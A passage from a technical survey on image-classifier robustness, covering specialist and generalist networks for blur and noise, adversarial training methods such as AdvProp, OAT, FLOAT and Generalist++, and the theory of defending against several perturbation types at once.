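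Other work also suggests that the early layers are important. Zhou, Song and Cheung (2017), in *On Classification of Distorted Images with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, fine-tuned different numbers of layers on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). Fine-tuning the first three layers did about as well as fine-tuning all of them, although the two networks had only four and five trainable layers. Zhou and colleagues also measured how much edge strength varied across the outputs of the last convolutional layer on CIFAR-10. Blur reduced this variation, and fine-tuning restored it to roughly its level on clean pictures.

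In a larger test on ImageNet, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned only the first three layers of AlexNet, an older and shallower network than VGG16. Its error on distorted pictures fell from 53.1% to 47.7%, while its error on clean pictures stayed at 42.9%. Bianchi, Vendra and colleagues (2019) retrained individual filters instead of whole layers, choosing those whose outputs changed most between clean and distorted pictures. They report in *Improving Image Classification Robustness through Selective CNN-Filters Fine-Tuning* that this recovered most of the lost accuracy.

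### Longer lists, and distortions left off them

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, studied distortions including low contrast, blur, rotation and two kinds of noise. They trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on ImageNet photographs grouped into 16 broad classes such as "dog" and "chair". Nine networks each trained on one kind of image, including one on undistorted colour photographs. Each network trained on a distortion beat human observers by a wide margin on that distortion, though the observers saw each picture for only a fifth of a second.

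The specialists did not transfer well to other distortions. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, performed close to chance on uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel. The reverse was also true, even though people find the two kinds of noise hard to tell apart.

Geirhos and colleagues then trained networks on uniform noise together with one other distortion. These networks did better than the single-distortion networks on the distortions they had trained on and on a few others. However, they trained for 200 epochs (passes through the training set), while the single-distortion networks trained for 100. A network trained on uniform noise alone also improved with 200 epochs, so the longer training may explain most of the difference. Half the pictures in each epoch had each distortion, so a paired network trained on its second distortion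 as often as the network trained on that distortion alone. The results therefore show neither a clear penalty nor a clear benefit from training one network on both distortions.

Two further networks were trained on every kind of image except one kind of noise. Each reached high accuracy on all eight kinds it was trained on. This is a good result for a generalist, because 200 epochs divided among eight kinds is 25 epochs of each, a quarter of what a specialist had. But on the noise left out of training, they scored only 11% to 14%, compared with about 6% for chance and over 70% for a specialist in that noise.

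Mu and Gilmer (2019) ran the same kind of test in *MNIST-C*, using 31 corruptions of handwritten digits. A small network trained on clean digits averaged 90.4% accuracy on the corrupted ones. Fine-tuning it on 30 of the corruptions raised its average accuracy on the one left out to only 91.7%, while fine-tuning it on all 31 raised the average to 98.0%.

The average improvement is small, but accuracy on some individual corruptions rose or fell sharply. Shifting the digit sideways or up and down reduced the clean network's accuracy to 56.3%. Training on the other corruptions raised this to 87.4%, probably because some of them also move parts of the digit. For a vertical stripe of inverted pixels, training on the other corruptions lowered accuracy from 91.5% to 75.4%.

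Mu and Gilmer also published specialist results for 15 of the corruptions. The specialists average 99.1% accuracy on these and the generalist 97.5%. The gap is only 1.6 points, but the generalist makes nearly three times as many errors. It does worst on an edge filter that leaves only outlines, scoring 95.7% to the specialist's 99.1%.

These tests give a developer a reason to list the known shifts precisely. "Noise" is too broad an entry if a network trained on one kind of noise fails on another.

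### Conflicting reports on joint training

Some earlier evidence seems to contradict these small gaps. According to Dodge and Karam, Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on both noise and blur had a much higher error than the average for networks trained on only one of the two. Hossain, Teng and colleagues (2018) repeat this description in *Distortion Robust Image Classification Using Deep Convolutional Neural Network*.

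Zhou and colleagues ran a different experiment, in which each picture in the combined condition had motion blur, defocus blur and noise. Such a picture is harder for any network to classify than one with a single distortion. The higher error therefore does not measure how much accuracy one network loses when it is trained on several distortions, and it does not contradict Dodge and Karam's results.

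In their own experiments, also with VGG16, Hossain and colleagues found some larger gaps. On CIFAR-10, a generalist for Gaussian noise and blur was about 4 points behind each specialist. On ImageNet, it was 1.1 points behind the noise specialist and 9.7 behind the blur specialist. A generalist trained on three more distortions, including motion blur, was 6.1 points behind on noise but 1.6 behind on blur. Training on motion blur may have helped it with the other blur.

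One possible reason for the larger gaps is that the noise was much heavier. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as the stated variances imply, the lightest noise in these tests had a standard deviation of about 81 on the scale Dodge and Karam used, and their heaviest was 100. Another possible reason is that the specialists and generalists may not have been trained very well. Hossain and colleagues compared them with their own new network, which was trained on photographs with random amounts of mostly fine detail removed. It scored 43.9% on blurred ImageNet pictures, while the blur specialist scored 39.9%. Removing fine detail is similar to blurring, but a specialist trained on the test distortion should still have been hard to beat.

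The same experiments include Dodge and Karam's mixture, extended to all five distortions. Averaged over clean and distorted pictures, it beat the single network trained on all five by about half a point or less on each of three datasets, so the router and extra networks helped very little with this longer list of distortions.

### Keeping clean accuracy

The simplest way to protect accuracy on clean pictures is to keep them in the training data. Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016), in *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, fine-tuned VGG16 for three epochs on ImageNet with and without sharp pictures. The table gives top-5 accuracy, the percentage of pictures whose correct class is among the network's five best guesses.

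| Fine-tuned on | Sharp | Medium defocus | Heavy defocus | Horizontal motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 90.88 | 81.48 | 60.97 | 83.32 |
| Heavy defocus only | 16.10 | 67.03 | 88.43 | 28.02 |
| Sharp and heavy defocus | 91.03 | 85.39 | 87.88 | 80.62 |
| Sharp and four strengths of defocus | 90.59 | 89.44 | 87.01 | 80.66 |

A network trained without sharp pictures almost loses the ability to classify them. Including them in training raises accuracy on sharp pictures by about 75 points and lowers it on heavy blur by about half a point. A single network can also cover four strengths of defocus, with accuracy on sharp pictures falling by 0.3 points. Its accuracy on horizontal motion blur falls by nearly 3 points, so the benefit does not extend to blur in general. Dodge and Karam cite this work as their reason for leaving half of each training batch clean.

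Hossain and colleagues' networks lost far more accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures. It fell from 92.6% to 74.1% for the network fine-tuned on five distortions and to 49.6% for the one fine-tuned only on noise. Hossain and colleagues do not state what share of the fine-tuning pictures was clean. A low share would explain the losses, and the very heavy noise might too.

Even with clean pictures in the mix, some loss can remain. Zhang, Yu and colleagues, in *Auxiliary Training*, trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with noise, blur, rotation and changes in contrast and brightness. Its clean accuracy was 93.53%, compared with 94.75% after standard training. They avoided this loss by using shift identity during training and then removing the parts that depended on it:

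1. Clean and corrupted pictures pass through the same convolutional layers. The clean ones then go to the main classifier, and each type of corrupted picture goes to an auxiliary classifier of its own.
2. One part of the training loss rewards the auxiliary classifiers for agreeing with the main classifier's answer on the clean version of the same picture.
3. Later in training, a penalty pulls the weights of all the classifiers together until they are the same.
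4. The developer discards the auxiliary classifiers. What remains is an ordinary generalist.

This network reached 96.02% accuracy on clean pictures and made fewer errors on corrupted ones than the network trained with ordinary augmentation. On ImageNet, the improvement over standard training was smaller, with accuracy on clean pictures rising from 69.21% to 69.94%.

Batch normalisation accounts for much of the gain. During training, the method normalises clean and corrupted pictures separately and stores statistics only from the clean ones. When Zhang and colleagues removed this feature on CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes, clean accuracy fell from 79.47% to 76.37%, below the 77.09% of standard training. Errors on corrupted pictures hardly changed. The method also gives each type of corrupted picture a twentieth of the weight of clean pictures in the loss, which may also favour clean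 accuracy.

Another option is to run two networks on every picture. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021) trained one expert on noise and blur to handle high-frequency corruptions, which affect fine detail. They trained another on changes in contrast to handle low-frequency corruptions, which change broad areas of the picture. The system averages the two predictions, without a router.

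Training the high-frequency expert also included a smoothing penalty. The penalty is proportional to the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring values in the first layer's outputs, so it discourages sudden jumps. On clean pictures from 100 ImageNet classes, the high-frequency expert had an error of 16.0% and the low-frequency expert 11.8%. Averaging the two gave an error of 11.7%, which made up for the high-frequency expert's lower accuracy.

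Saikia and colleagues also ran a control that Dodge and Karam's study lacks, a pair of networks that were both trained on all the distortions. All the networks below had the same basic training on varied alterations of each picture. The last column gives the average error over fifteen corruptions, most of which were not used in fine-tuning.

| Pair of networks | Clean error (%) | Corruption error (%) |
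|---|---|---|
| No further fine-tuning | 10.9 | 39.1 |
| Both fine-tuned on noise, blur and contrast | 11.0 | 29.0 |
| One on noise and blur, the other on contrast | 11.4 | 28.4 |
| The same two experts, with the smoothing penalty on the first | 11.7 | 25.9 |

Dividing the distortions between the networks reduced the corruption error by 0.6 points and raised the clean error by 0.4 points. The smoothing penalty had a larger effect than the division. On the full ImageNet, the final pair had a clean error of 22.7%, compared with 23.9% for a single network with standard training.

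These experiments date from 2021 or earlier, and all of them used convolutional networks. They do not show how large the gap is for vision transformers or for networks pretrained on much larger image collections. More capacity and better pretraining should help a generalist if the gap comes from a small network or from overfitting a few thousand photographs, but they would help the specialists too.

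## Clean and adversarial images in one network

An adversarial example is a picture that an attacker has altered to make a particular network misclassify it, often with a change too small for a person to notice. Attacks of a given type count as a known shift because a program can generate them for any training picture. Unlike blur and noise, though, the attacks depend on the network's weights, so the attacked pictures change as training proceeds. Training against them often lowers clean accuracy by five points or more, and the drop tends to be larger than from training on moderate blur or noise.

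### Adversarial training

An attacker usually works within a budget $\epsilon$, the most by which any colour value in the picture may change. A budget of 4/255 means four steps on the scale from 0 to 255. Let $\delta$ be the change to picture $x$ and let $L$ be the loss, which is high when the network gives the correct label $y$ a low probability. Adversarial training looks for weights $\theta$ that solve

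$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{|\delta_i| \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the developer's. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. Start from the picture, often with a small random change.
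2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every colour value, which gives the direction that raises the loss.
3. Move every value a small fixed step in that direction.
4. Pull back any value that is now more than $\epsilon$ from where it started.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

The developer then trains the network on the attacked pictures with their correct labels. Each attack step needs another forward and backward pass through the network, so a seven-step attack makes training several times slower.

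Robust accuracy is a network's accuracy on test images altered to fool that network. A weak attack makes this figure too high, so the number of attack steps matters. AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks, is a stricter test than a few steps of PGD.

Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting Adapters with Adversarial Training*, trained the same vision transformer on ImageNet with and without attacks. Standard training gave 82.64% accuracy on clean images and 0% on images attacked with perturbations of up to 4/255. Adversarial training raised accuracy on attacked images to 56.19% but lowered clean accuracy by 5.8 points, to 76.88%. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, Kundu, Sundaresan and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Mixture Once-for-All Adversarial Training for Efficient In-Situ Trade-off*, report a 7.4-point drop in clean accuracy for a ResNet34. Wang, Mo and colleagues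 (2025), in *Generalist++*, report a clean ImageNet accuracy of 64.02% for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The same network reaches about 76.7% with standard training, a difference of about 12.7 points.

### Why clean accuracy falls

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, review several explanations for why adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images. According to Tsipras and colleagues, some loss is provably unavoidable because a robust classifier has to learn different features from a standard one. It can't rely on features that predict the label well but are easy for an attacker to change.

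Suppose a classifier has to tell cats from dogs. The animal's shape indicates the right answer 90% of the time, and no attack within the budget can change the shape. The classifier also has a hundred texture measurements, each averaging 0.25 for cats and −0.25 for dogs, with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 1. One measurement is right only about 60% of the time, but the average of all hundred is right 99.4% of the time. An attacker who can shift each measurement by 0.5 can swap the textures of cats and dogs, which makes the average right only 0.6% of the time.

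After the attack, a cat's texture measurements have the same distribution as an untouched dog's. This is the case from the theory above where the same input requires different answers under different shifts. If a system had the information that the picture was clean, it could use the textures and reach 99.4%. Without that information, a system that has to withstand attacks can do little better than the 90% it gets from shape, however much data or capacity it has.

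Other researchers attribute the loss to limited data. If learning a robust classifier takes more examples than learning a standard one, an adversarially trained network may overfit its training pictures, and more of them would reduce the loss. Rebuffi and colleagues' results fit the robustness part of this claim. With heavy data augmentation (random alterations of the training pictures), their adversarially trained transformer reached 54.15% accuracy against a stronger set of attacks, compared with an earlier record of 47.60%, but it still lost nearly six points on clean pictures.

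In a third group of explanations, the cause is the training method. The attacks used in training may be stronger than necessary, or clean and adversarial images may interfere with each other in shared layers. Xie and colleagues favoured the interference explanation and designed a method to remove the interference.

### AdvProp

The simplest way to train one network on both kinds of picture is to add the loss on clean pictures to the loss on attacked ones. Xie and colleagues found that this lowered a ResNet-50's clean accuracy on ImageNet by 3.2 points. They suspected the batch normalisation layers, whose stored statistics describe neither kind of picture well when a batch mixes the two. Their method, AdvProp, gives the network a second, auxiliary set of these layers. Each training step works as follows:

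1. Take a batch of clean pictures.
2. Attack the network while it uses the auxiliary normalisation layers, which produces an attacked copy of the batch.
3. Compute the loss on the clean batch with the main normalisation layers.
4. Compute the loss on the attacked batch with the auxiliary ones.
5. Add the two losses and update the weights. All the other layers learn from both batches.

After training, the developer discards the auxiliary layers, leaving an ordinary network the same size as one trained only on clean images. The table gives its accuracy on clean ImageNet images. EfficientNet-B7 is a large convolutional network and is stronger than the ResNets.

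| Network | Clean pictures only | Clean and attacked, shared normalisation | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 73.5 | 77.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 79.0 | 77.0 | 79.8 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 85.2 |

Training on adversarial images can therefore raise clean accuracy. Xie and colleagues attribute the improvement to reduced overfitting, since the adversarial images act as extra training data. EfficientNet-B7 also improved on shifts absent from its training. Its mean corruption error fell from 59.4% to 52.9%, and its accuracy on a set of unusually hard natural photographs rose from 37.7% to 44.7%.

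For small EfficientNets, the gain on clean images was at most 0.4 points. Xie and colleagues reported the best of four attack strengths for each network, chosen on the same validation images used to measure the gain, so part of such a small gain may be luck. The gain for B7 is less likely to be luck because it was at least 0.5 points at every strength.

Larger EfficientNets benefited less from separate normalisation. AdvProp beat shared normalisation by 0.9 points on the smallest, B0, and by 0.1 on B7. This suggests that limited capacity causes part of the interference. But size doesn't fully explain it, because even a ResNet-200 lost 1.4 points with shared normalisation. Separate normalisation also still helped B7 on corrupted images, where its mean corruption error was 52.9% with AdvProp and 56.0% with shared normalisation.

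AdvProp uses attacked pictures to improve accuracy on clean ones, much as developers use rotated or cropped pictures. It does not make the deployed network resistant to attack. The loss on attacked pictures always passes through the auxiliary layers, so the network is never trained to classify those pictures correctly with the main layers. When the developer discards the auxiliary layers, this also removes the tested defence.

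### A trade-off that the user sets

A developer who wants the robustness as well could keep both sets of layers and switch between them. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Once-for-All Adversarial Training*, went further and built a network with a continuous setting. Many versions of adversarial training minimise

$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{clean}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{attacked}},$$

where the developer picks the weight $\lambda$ before training. A $\lambda$ of 0 is standard training, and a $\lambda$ of 1 is training on attacked pictures alone. Any other balance requires a new network. Once-for-All Adversarial Training (OAT) makes $\lambda$ an input to the network, so the user can choose it after training.

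For every training picture, OAT draws $\lambda$ at random from 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 1. The same value sets the balance of the loss and goes into the network, where small additional networks turn it into a scale and an offset for each channel $c$:

$$\tilde{h}_c = \gamma_c(\lambda)\, h_c + \beta_c(\lambda).$$

Here $h_c$ is the channel's output after batch normalisation. The network therefore learns to behave like one trained at whatever $\lambda$ it receives. The user sets $\lambda$ to reflect how much they care about attacks, regardless of whether a given image has been attacked.

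A first version of OAT with ordinary batch normalisation failed. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos, robust accuracy stayed between 61.8% and 62.6% as $\lambda$ went from 1 to 0.1, and clean accuracy stayed below 94%. To find out why, Wang and colleagues trained separate networks on CIFAR-10 at different values of $\lambda$ and compared the statistics of their last normalisation layers. The statistics for $\lambda = 0$ differed from all the others, even those for 0.1, while the rest largely overlapped. The team therefore gave OAT two sets of normalisation layers, one for $\lambda = 0$ and one for every other value.

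With this change, a single network covered the range from 94.43% clean and 62.16% robust accuracy to 97.07% clean and 37.32% robust accuracy. At most settings, it nearly matched or slightly outperformed networks trained separately for the same $\lambda$. It also worked at values of $\lambda$ not used in training, such as 0.15 and 0.5.

### Which parameters have to be separate

AdvProp and OAT both duplicate whole normalisation layers, which contain the stored statistics and the learned scales and offsets, so their results do not show which of these matters. Rebuffi and colleagues tested this by training a ResNet-50 on clean and attacked ImageNet pictures together. When the two kinds of picture shared everything, robust accuracy fell almost to zero by the end of training. It was above 34% with two full sets of normalisation layers, and about the same with shared statistics but separate scales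 and offsets.

They also tried two types of normalisation that compute the mean and variance for each picture separately, so that mixed batches cannot distort them. Without duplication, these networks still lost their robustness, and separate scales and offsets restored it, which suggests that distorted statistics were not the cause. This is evidence against Xie and colleagues' explanation of why AdvProp works, but not against the method. It is also consistent with Wu and Johnson's finding that a network can adapt to shared statistics if it is trained with them.

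Rebuffi and colleagues then looked for the smallest set of parameters that had to be separate. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches, represents each as a list of numbers, and processes these lists together with one additional learned list, the classification token. The team duplicated only this token, which has 768 numbers, in a network with 86 million parameters. Swapping one token for the other switches the network between a clean mode and a robust mode. The figures below are percentages on ImageNet, with a 40-step attack.

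| Training | Clean pictures | Attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures only | 82.64 | 0 |
| Attacked pictures only | 76.88 | 56.19 |
| Both, all parameters shared | 82.37 | 0 |
| Both, two tokens: clean mode | 83.56 | 0.01 |
| Both, two tokens: robust mode | 77.69 | 49.87 |

Duplicating larger parts, such as all the normalisation scales and offsets or the layer that reads in the patches, gave nearly the same results. Weighting attacked pictures slightly more in training raised the clean mode's accuracy to 83.76% on clean pictures and the robust mode's to 52.19% on attacked ones. That puts the clean mode 1.1 points above the clean specialist and the robust mode 4.0 points below the robust specialist. Against the stronger set of attacks, the robust mode scores 49.55%, which is 4.6 points below the robust specialist's 54.15%.

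A generalist can do better than the 0% in the third row. Rebuffi and colleagues used only two attack steps in training to save time, and their fully shared network learned to withstand that weak attack but not longer ones, a known failure of adversarial training. Wang, Mo and colleagues used ten steps to train a fully shared network for CIFAR-10 on an equal mix of clean and attacked pictures, and they report a robust accuracy of 44.81% under AutoAttack. Separate tokens prevented the collapse to 0%, but better training might have prevented it too.

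Interference in shared layers can explain why simple joint training lowers a ResNet's accuracy, since a few separate parameters remove that loss. It cannot explain why the robust mode remains about five points less accurate on clean images than standard training, or why the clean mode has no robustness. The two modes share 99.999% of their parameters and training data, yet neither does well on both clean and adversarial images.

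One would expect that pattern if the modes rely on different features. On pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, the improved network scores 56.48% in robust mode and 39.77% in clean mode. This fits the cats and dogs example, in which shape was the safer feature to rely on. None of these experiments varied the number of training pictures, so more data might still reduce the loss.

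### Cheaper switches

OAT's additional networks make a ResNet34 about 1.47 times as large. Its results also depend heavily on which values of $\lambda$ the developer uses in training. Kundu, Pedram and colleagues (2022), in *A Fast and Efficient Conditional Learning for Tunable Trade-off*, found that other choices changed clean accuracy by up to 11 points and robust accuracy by up to 22. Their own method, FLOAT, trains only the two extremes. For clean pictures it uses the weights $\theta$ as they are. For attacked pictures it uses

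$$\hat\theta = \theta + \alpha\,\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is random noise with the same spread as the layer's weights and $\alpha$ is a single learned number per layer. Each mode also has its own normalisation layers. FLOAT adds almost no parameters and trains up to 1.43 times as fast as OAT.

After training, the user can scale the noise to get settings between the extremes. But much of the change comes from the normalisation layers, which have no intermediate setting. With the noise setting at 0.2, using the clean layers instead of the robust ones raised clean accuracy by about 5 points and lowered robust accuracy by about 12, averaged over five datasets, though the two versions also scaled the noise slightly differently. OAT shows a similar sharp drop in robustness where it switches normalisation layers.

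Kundu and colleagues (2023) combined this method with sparse weights in a network called SMART. Its two modes share all the weights in the first two blocks. In the last two blocks, each mode uses half of the weights, and a quarter of the weights belong to both modes. By the paper's count, SMART needs 0.54 times as many non-zero weights as a full ResNet34. The table compares the methods on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and a seven-step attack.

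| Method | Clean mode, clean pictures | Clean mode, attacked | Robust mode, clean pictures | Robust mode, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate networks | 94.81 | 0.84 | 87.43 | 55.72 |
| OAT | 92.82 | 21.72 | 88.15 | 53.67 |
| FLOAT | 95.22 | 21.97 | 89.01 | 56.31 |
| SMART | 95.26 | 19.36 | 89.04 | 57.84 |

FLOAT and SMART match or beat the separate networks in both modes, so sharing weights does not reduce accuracy here and even seems to help. When Kundu and colleagues stopped SMART's two modes from sharing weights in the later blocks, the robust mode's accuracy fell to 84.60% on clean images and 51.56% on attacked ones. Making the early blocks sparse as well lowered it to 43.20% and 9.68%.

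Two things could make these results look better than they are. The developers of FLOAT and SMART ran the comparison, and OAT might have done better with a different choice of $\lambda$. Random noise in the weights can also distort the gradients an attacker uses without making the network much safer. Kundu and colleagues addressed the second concern by testing FLOAT against a version of AutoAttack designed for randomised defences, and FLOAT still did better than separately trained networks.

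OAT also has a variant that can run at several widths, using only some of its channels on devices with little memory. *SOLAR* (Tareen, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gave each width its own output layer. This raised clean accuracy by up to 4.71 points and robust accuracy by up to 7.71 points on CIFAR-10, and by up to 1.76 and 1.26 points on CIFAR-100. The gains show that networks of different widths can interfere with each other in a shared output layer. The experiment does not test whether clean and adversarial images also interfere there, because the clean and robust settings at a given width still share an output layer.

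### One network without a switch

*Generalist++* describes a way to obtain a single set of weights for both kinds of picture. Two networks with the same architecture train side by side, one on clean pictures with weights $\theta_1$ and one on attacked pictures with weights $\theta_2$. A third set of weights, $\theta_g$, follows a running average of the two:

$$\theta_g \leftarrow 0.999\,\theta_g + 0.001\,\big(\gamma\,\theta_1 + (1-\gamma)\,\theta_2\big).$$

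The two networks train independently for the first 75 of 120 epochs. After that, the method periodically replaces both networks' weights with their average, and training continues from there. The developer deploys only the averaged network, which is a generalist.

Averaging the weights of two networks usually produces a network that performs badly. When Rebuffi and colleagues averaged a standard and an adversarially trained transformer in equal parts, clean accuracy fell to 0.14%. Copying the average back to both networks probably prevents this by keeping their weights close. The theory in *Generalist++* is consistent with this explanation. It bounds how much the averaged network's loss can change when one training example changes, and the bound grows with the squared distance between each network's weights and the previous average.

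The table gives results under AutoAttack for a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.32 | 46.11 | 64.02 | 34.96 |
| Equal mix of clean and attacked pictures | 89.27 | 44.81 | – | – |
| Averaged network | 91.03 | 52.91 | 65.48 | 35.88 |

On CIFAR-10, the averaged network does much better than either alternative on both clean and adversarial images. Some of this gain may come from averaging the weights over many training steps, which can improve even a single adversarially trained network. Training two networks also takes more computation than training one.

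The gains on ImageNet are much smaller, at 1.5 and 0.9 points. They could partly be chance, because the test used 5,000 pictures, which gives each accuracy a standard error of about 0.7 points. The clean accuracy of 65.48% is still about 11 points below what a ResNet-50 reaches with standard training, so much of the clean accuracy lost to robust training has not been recovered, at least on large photographs.

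### Who turns on the robust mode

A robust mode only helps if someone turns it on before the attacked picture arrives, a limitation that Rebuffi and colleagues acknowledge. The robust accuracy that matters is therefore that of the mode in use. In clean mode, their transformer classified about 0.01% of attacked pictures correctly, so it is undefended in that mode. The clean modes of OAT, FLOAT and SMART classified about 20% of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with 0.84% for an ordinary network. But the 20% was measured with a seven-step attack, and a stronger attack could only lower it.

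A user who cannot tell which pictures have been attacked has to choose one mode for all of them. In Rebuffi and colleagues' improved network, the robust mode loses 5.5 points on clean pictures (78.25% instead of 83.76%) and gains about 52 on attacked ones. If every error is equally bad, the robust mode is the better choice once the share of attacked pictures exceeds

$$\frac{5.5}{5.5 + 52.2} \approx 9.5\%.$$

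Few applications receive that many attacks, but some errors are usually worse than others. A photo album would normally run in clean mode, but an identity check might run in robust mode even if only one picture in ten thousand is an attack, because a single successful attack could let in an intruder.

An automatic attack detector would have to be very accurate to improve on this. Compared with running in robust mode all the time, it can gain at most 5.5 points of accuracy on clean pictures. If it misses one attacked picture in ten and those pictures are typical, robust accuracy drops by about 5 points. An attacker who knows about the detector can also design pictures to get past it. Maini and colleagues argue that a router and its specialists are hard to fool together, but that argument is weaker here because the clean mode has almost no robustness to attacked pictures that pass as clean.

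Rebuffi and colleagues propose a compromise that needs no detector. Because the two modes differ only in their tokens, a user can blend the tokens,

$$\beta\,\phi_{\text{clean}} + (1-\beta)\,\phi_{\text{robust}},$$

and run every picture through the result. An equal blend scores 81.49% on clean pictures, and sliding $\beta$ towards 0 gradually trades clean accuracy for robustness. Running both modes and averaging their predictions gives better combinations, but takes twice the computation. Neither option removes the trade-off. They let the user pick a point on it without training another network.

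Wang and colleagues suggest a different use for OAT, in which a self-driving car turns up the robustness setting when conditions are uncertain or adverse. This could make sense against tampered road signs, but it may be the wrong choice in bad weather. On ImageNet pictures with fifteen ordinary corruptions, including fog, snow and blur, Rebuffi and colleagues' network scores 69.92% in clean mode and 56.67% in robust mode, while a network trained only on clean pictures scores 64.45%. Training with attacks therefore improved accuracy on corrupted pictures only when the network ran in clean mode.

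## Several kinds of adversarial attack at once

The developers in the previous section prepared their networks for attackers who change every colour value slightly. An attacker could instead change a few pixels completely, or tilt the picture. Each type of attack is a known shift, and a developer can train one network on all of them. Such a network usually withstands each type a few percentage points less often than a network trained only on that type. It also has to withstand an attacker who picks the type after seeing which one works.

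### Three limits on a perturbation

Let $\delta$ be the list of changes to a picture's colour values. Researchers measure its size in three main ways:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_1 = \sum_i |\delta_i|.$$

The $\ell_\infty$ size is the largest change to any single value, the $\ell_1$ size is the total change, and the $\ell_2$ size is the straight-line distance between the two pictures. A CIFAR-10 picture has 1,024 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. With these values scaled from 0 to 1, *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2020) allowed an $\ell_\infty$ size of up to 0.03, an $\ell_2$ size of up to 0.5 or an $\ell_1$ size of up to 12. The table gives the sizes of three example perturbations, with sizes within these limits in bold.

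| Change to the picture | $\ell_\infty$ (limit 0.03) | $\ell_2$ (limit 0.5) | $\ell_1$ (limit 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value by 0.03 | **0.03** | 1.66 | 92.2 |
| 100 values by 0.05 | 0.05 | **0.5** | **5** |
| Four black pixels turned white | 1 | 3.46 | **12** |

An $\ell_\infty$ attacker therefore makes faint changes everywhere, while an $\ell_1$ attacker can make strong changes in a few places. Training a network only on faint changes gives it no examples of strong, isolated ones, such as four white dots.

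### Average and union accuracy

Suppose a developer considers $n$ types of attack, and let $S_i$ be the set of changes that type $i$ allows. Two summaries of a network $f$ are common:

$$\text{average} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Pr\big[f \text{ is right for every } \delta \in S_i\big], \qquad \text{union} = \Pr\big[f \text{ is right for every } \delta \in S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_n\big].$$

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network against $\ell_\infty$ attacks alone. It classified 92.0% of clean pictures correctly, 71.0% under $\ell_\infty$ attack and 16.4% under $\ell_1$ attack. The average over the two attacks, 43.7%, is the accuracy against an attacker who chooses between them by coin toss. A real attacker would try both and use whichever worked. Accuracy against that attacker is called union accuracy, and here it is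 16.4%.

Union accuracy cannot exceed the accuracy under the most damaging attack type. If one network matched the specialist on every type, its union accuracy could at best equal the lowest of the specialists' accuracies. It would reach that level only if it also misclassified, under the most damaging attack, every picture it misclassified under the others.

### Attacks that exclude each other

Tramèr and Boneh call two types of attack mutually exclusive if every classifier's average error across the two is at least $1/|C|$, where $|C|$ is the number of classes. With two equally common classes, this bound is one half, which is the error of a classifier that always gives the same answer.

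They proved that such pairs exist in a simple task where the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One feature $x_0$ equals $y$ with probability $p_0$ and $-y$ otherwise. The other $d$ features are independent normal variables with mean $y\eta$ and variance 1, where $\eta = \alpha/\sqrt{d}$ for some constant $\alpha$. The cats and dogs example in the previous section is a case of this task, where $x_0$ is the animal's shape, $p_0 = 0.9$, and the other features are 100 texture measurements with $\eta = 0.25$.

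An $\ell_\infty$ attacker with a limit of $2\eta$, here 0.5, can swap the textures of cats and dogs but cannot turn a shape of $+1$ into $-1$. An $\ell_1$ attacker with a limit of 2 can flip the shape, but would move the average of the textures by only 0.02 if it spread the whole limit over them. The table gives a classifier's accuracy when the attacker swaps either the textures or the shape.

| Classifier relies on | Clean | Textures swapped | Shape swapped |
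|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Average of the textures | 99.4% | 0.6% | 99.4% |

In both rows the two attacked accuracies add up to 100%. The proof shows that they do so for every classifier:

1. After the $\ell_\infty$ attack, a cat has a cat's shape and a dog's textures. After the $\ell_1$ attack, a dog has a cat's shape and a dog's textures. The two have exactly the same distribution.
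2. Suppose the classifier answers "cat" for a share $p$ of these animals. It is then right about a share $p$ of the cats and $1-p$ of the dogs.
3. Animals with a dog's shape and a cat's textures are either dogs after the $\ell_\infty$ attack or cats after the $\ell_1$ attack. Suppose the classifier answers "cat" for a share $q$ of them.
4. Its accuracy is $\tfrac12(1 + p - q)$ under the $\ell_\infty$ attack and $\tfrac12(1 + q - p)$ under the $\ell_1$ attack. The sum is 1 whatever $p$ and $q$ are.

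A stronger attack within the same limits as these two could only lower the total, so the average accuracy is at most one half, and the union accuracy cannot be higher.

The problem here is missing information, as it is when two hospitals disagree about a diagnosis. A system given the attack type could rely on shape against $\ell_\infty$ attacks and on texture against $\ell_1$ attacks, scoring 90% and about 99% respectively. A router can't supply the attack type, because the attacked animals as a whole look the same under both attacks.

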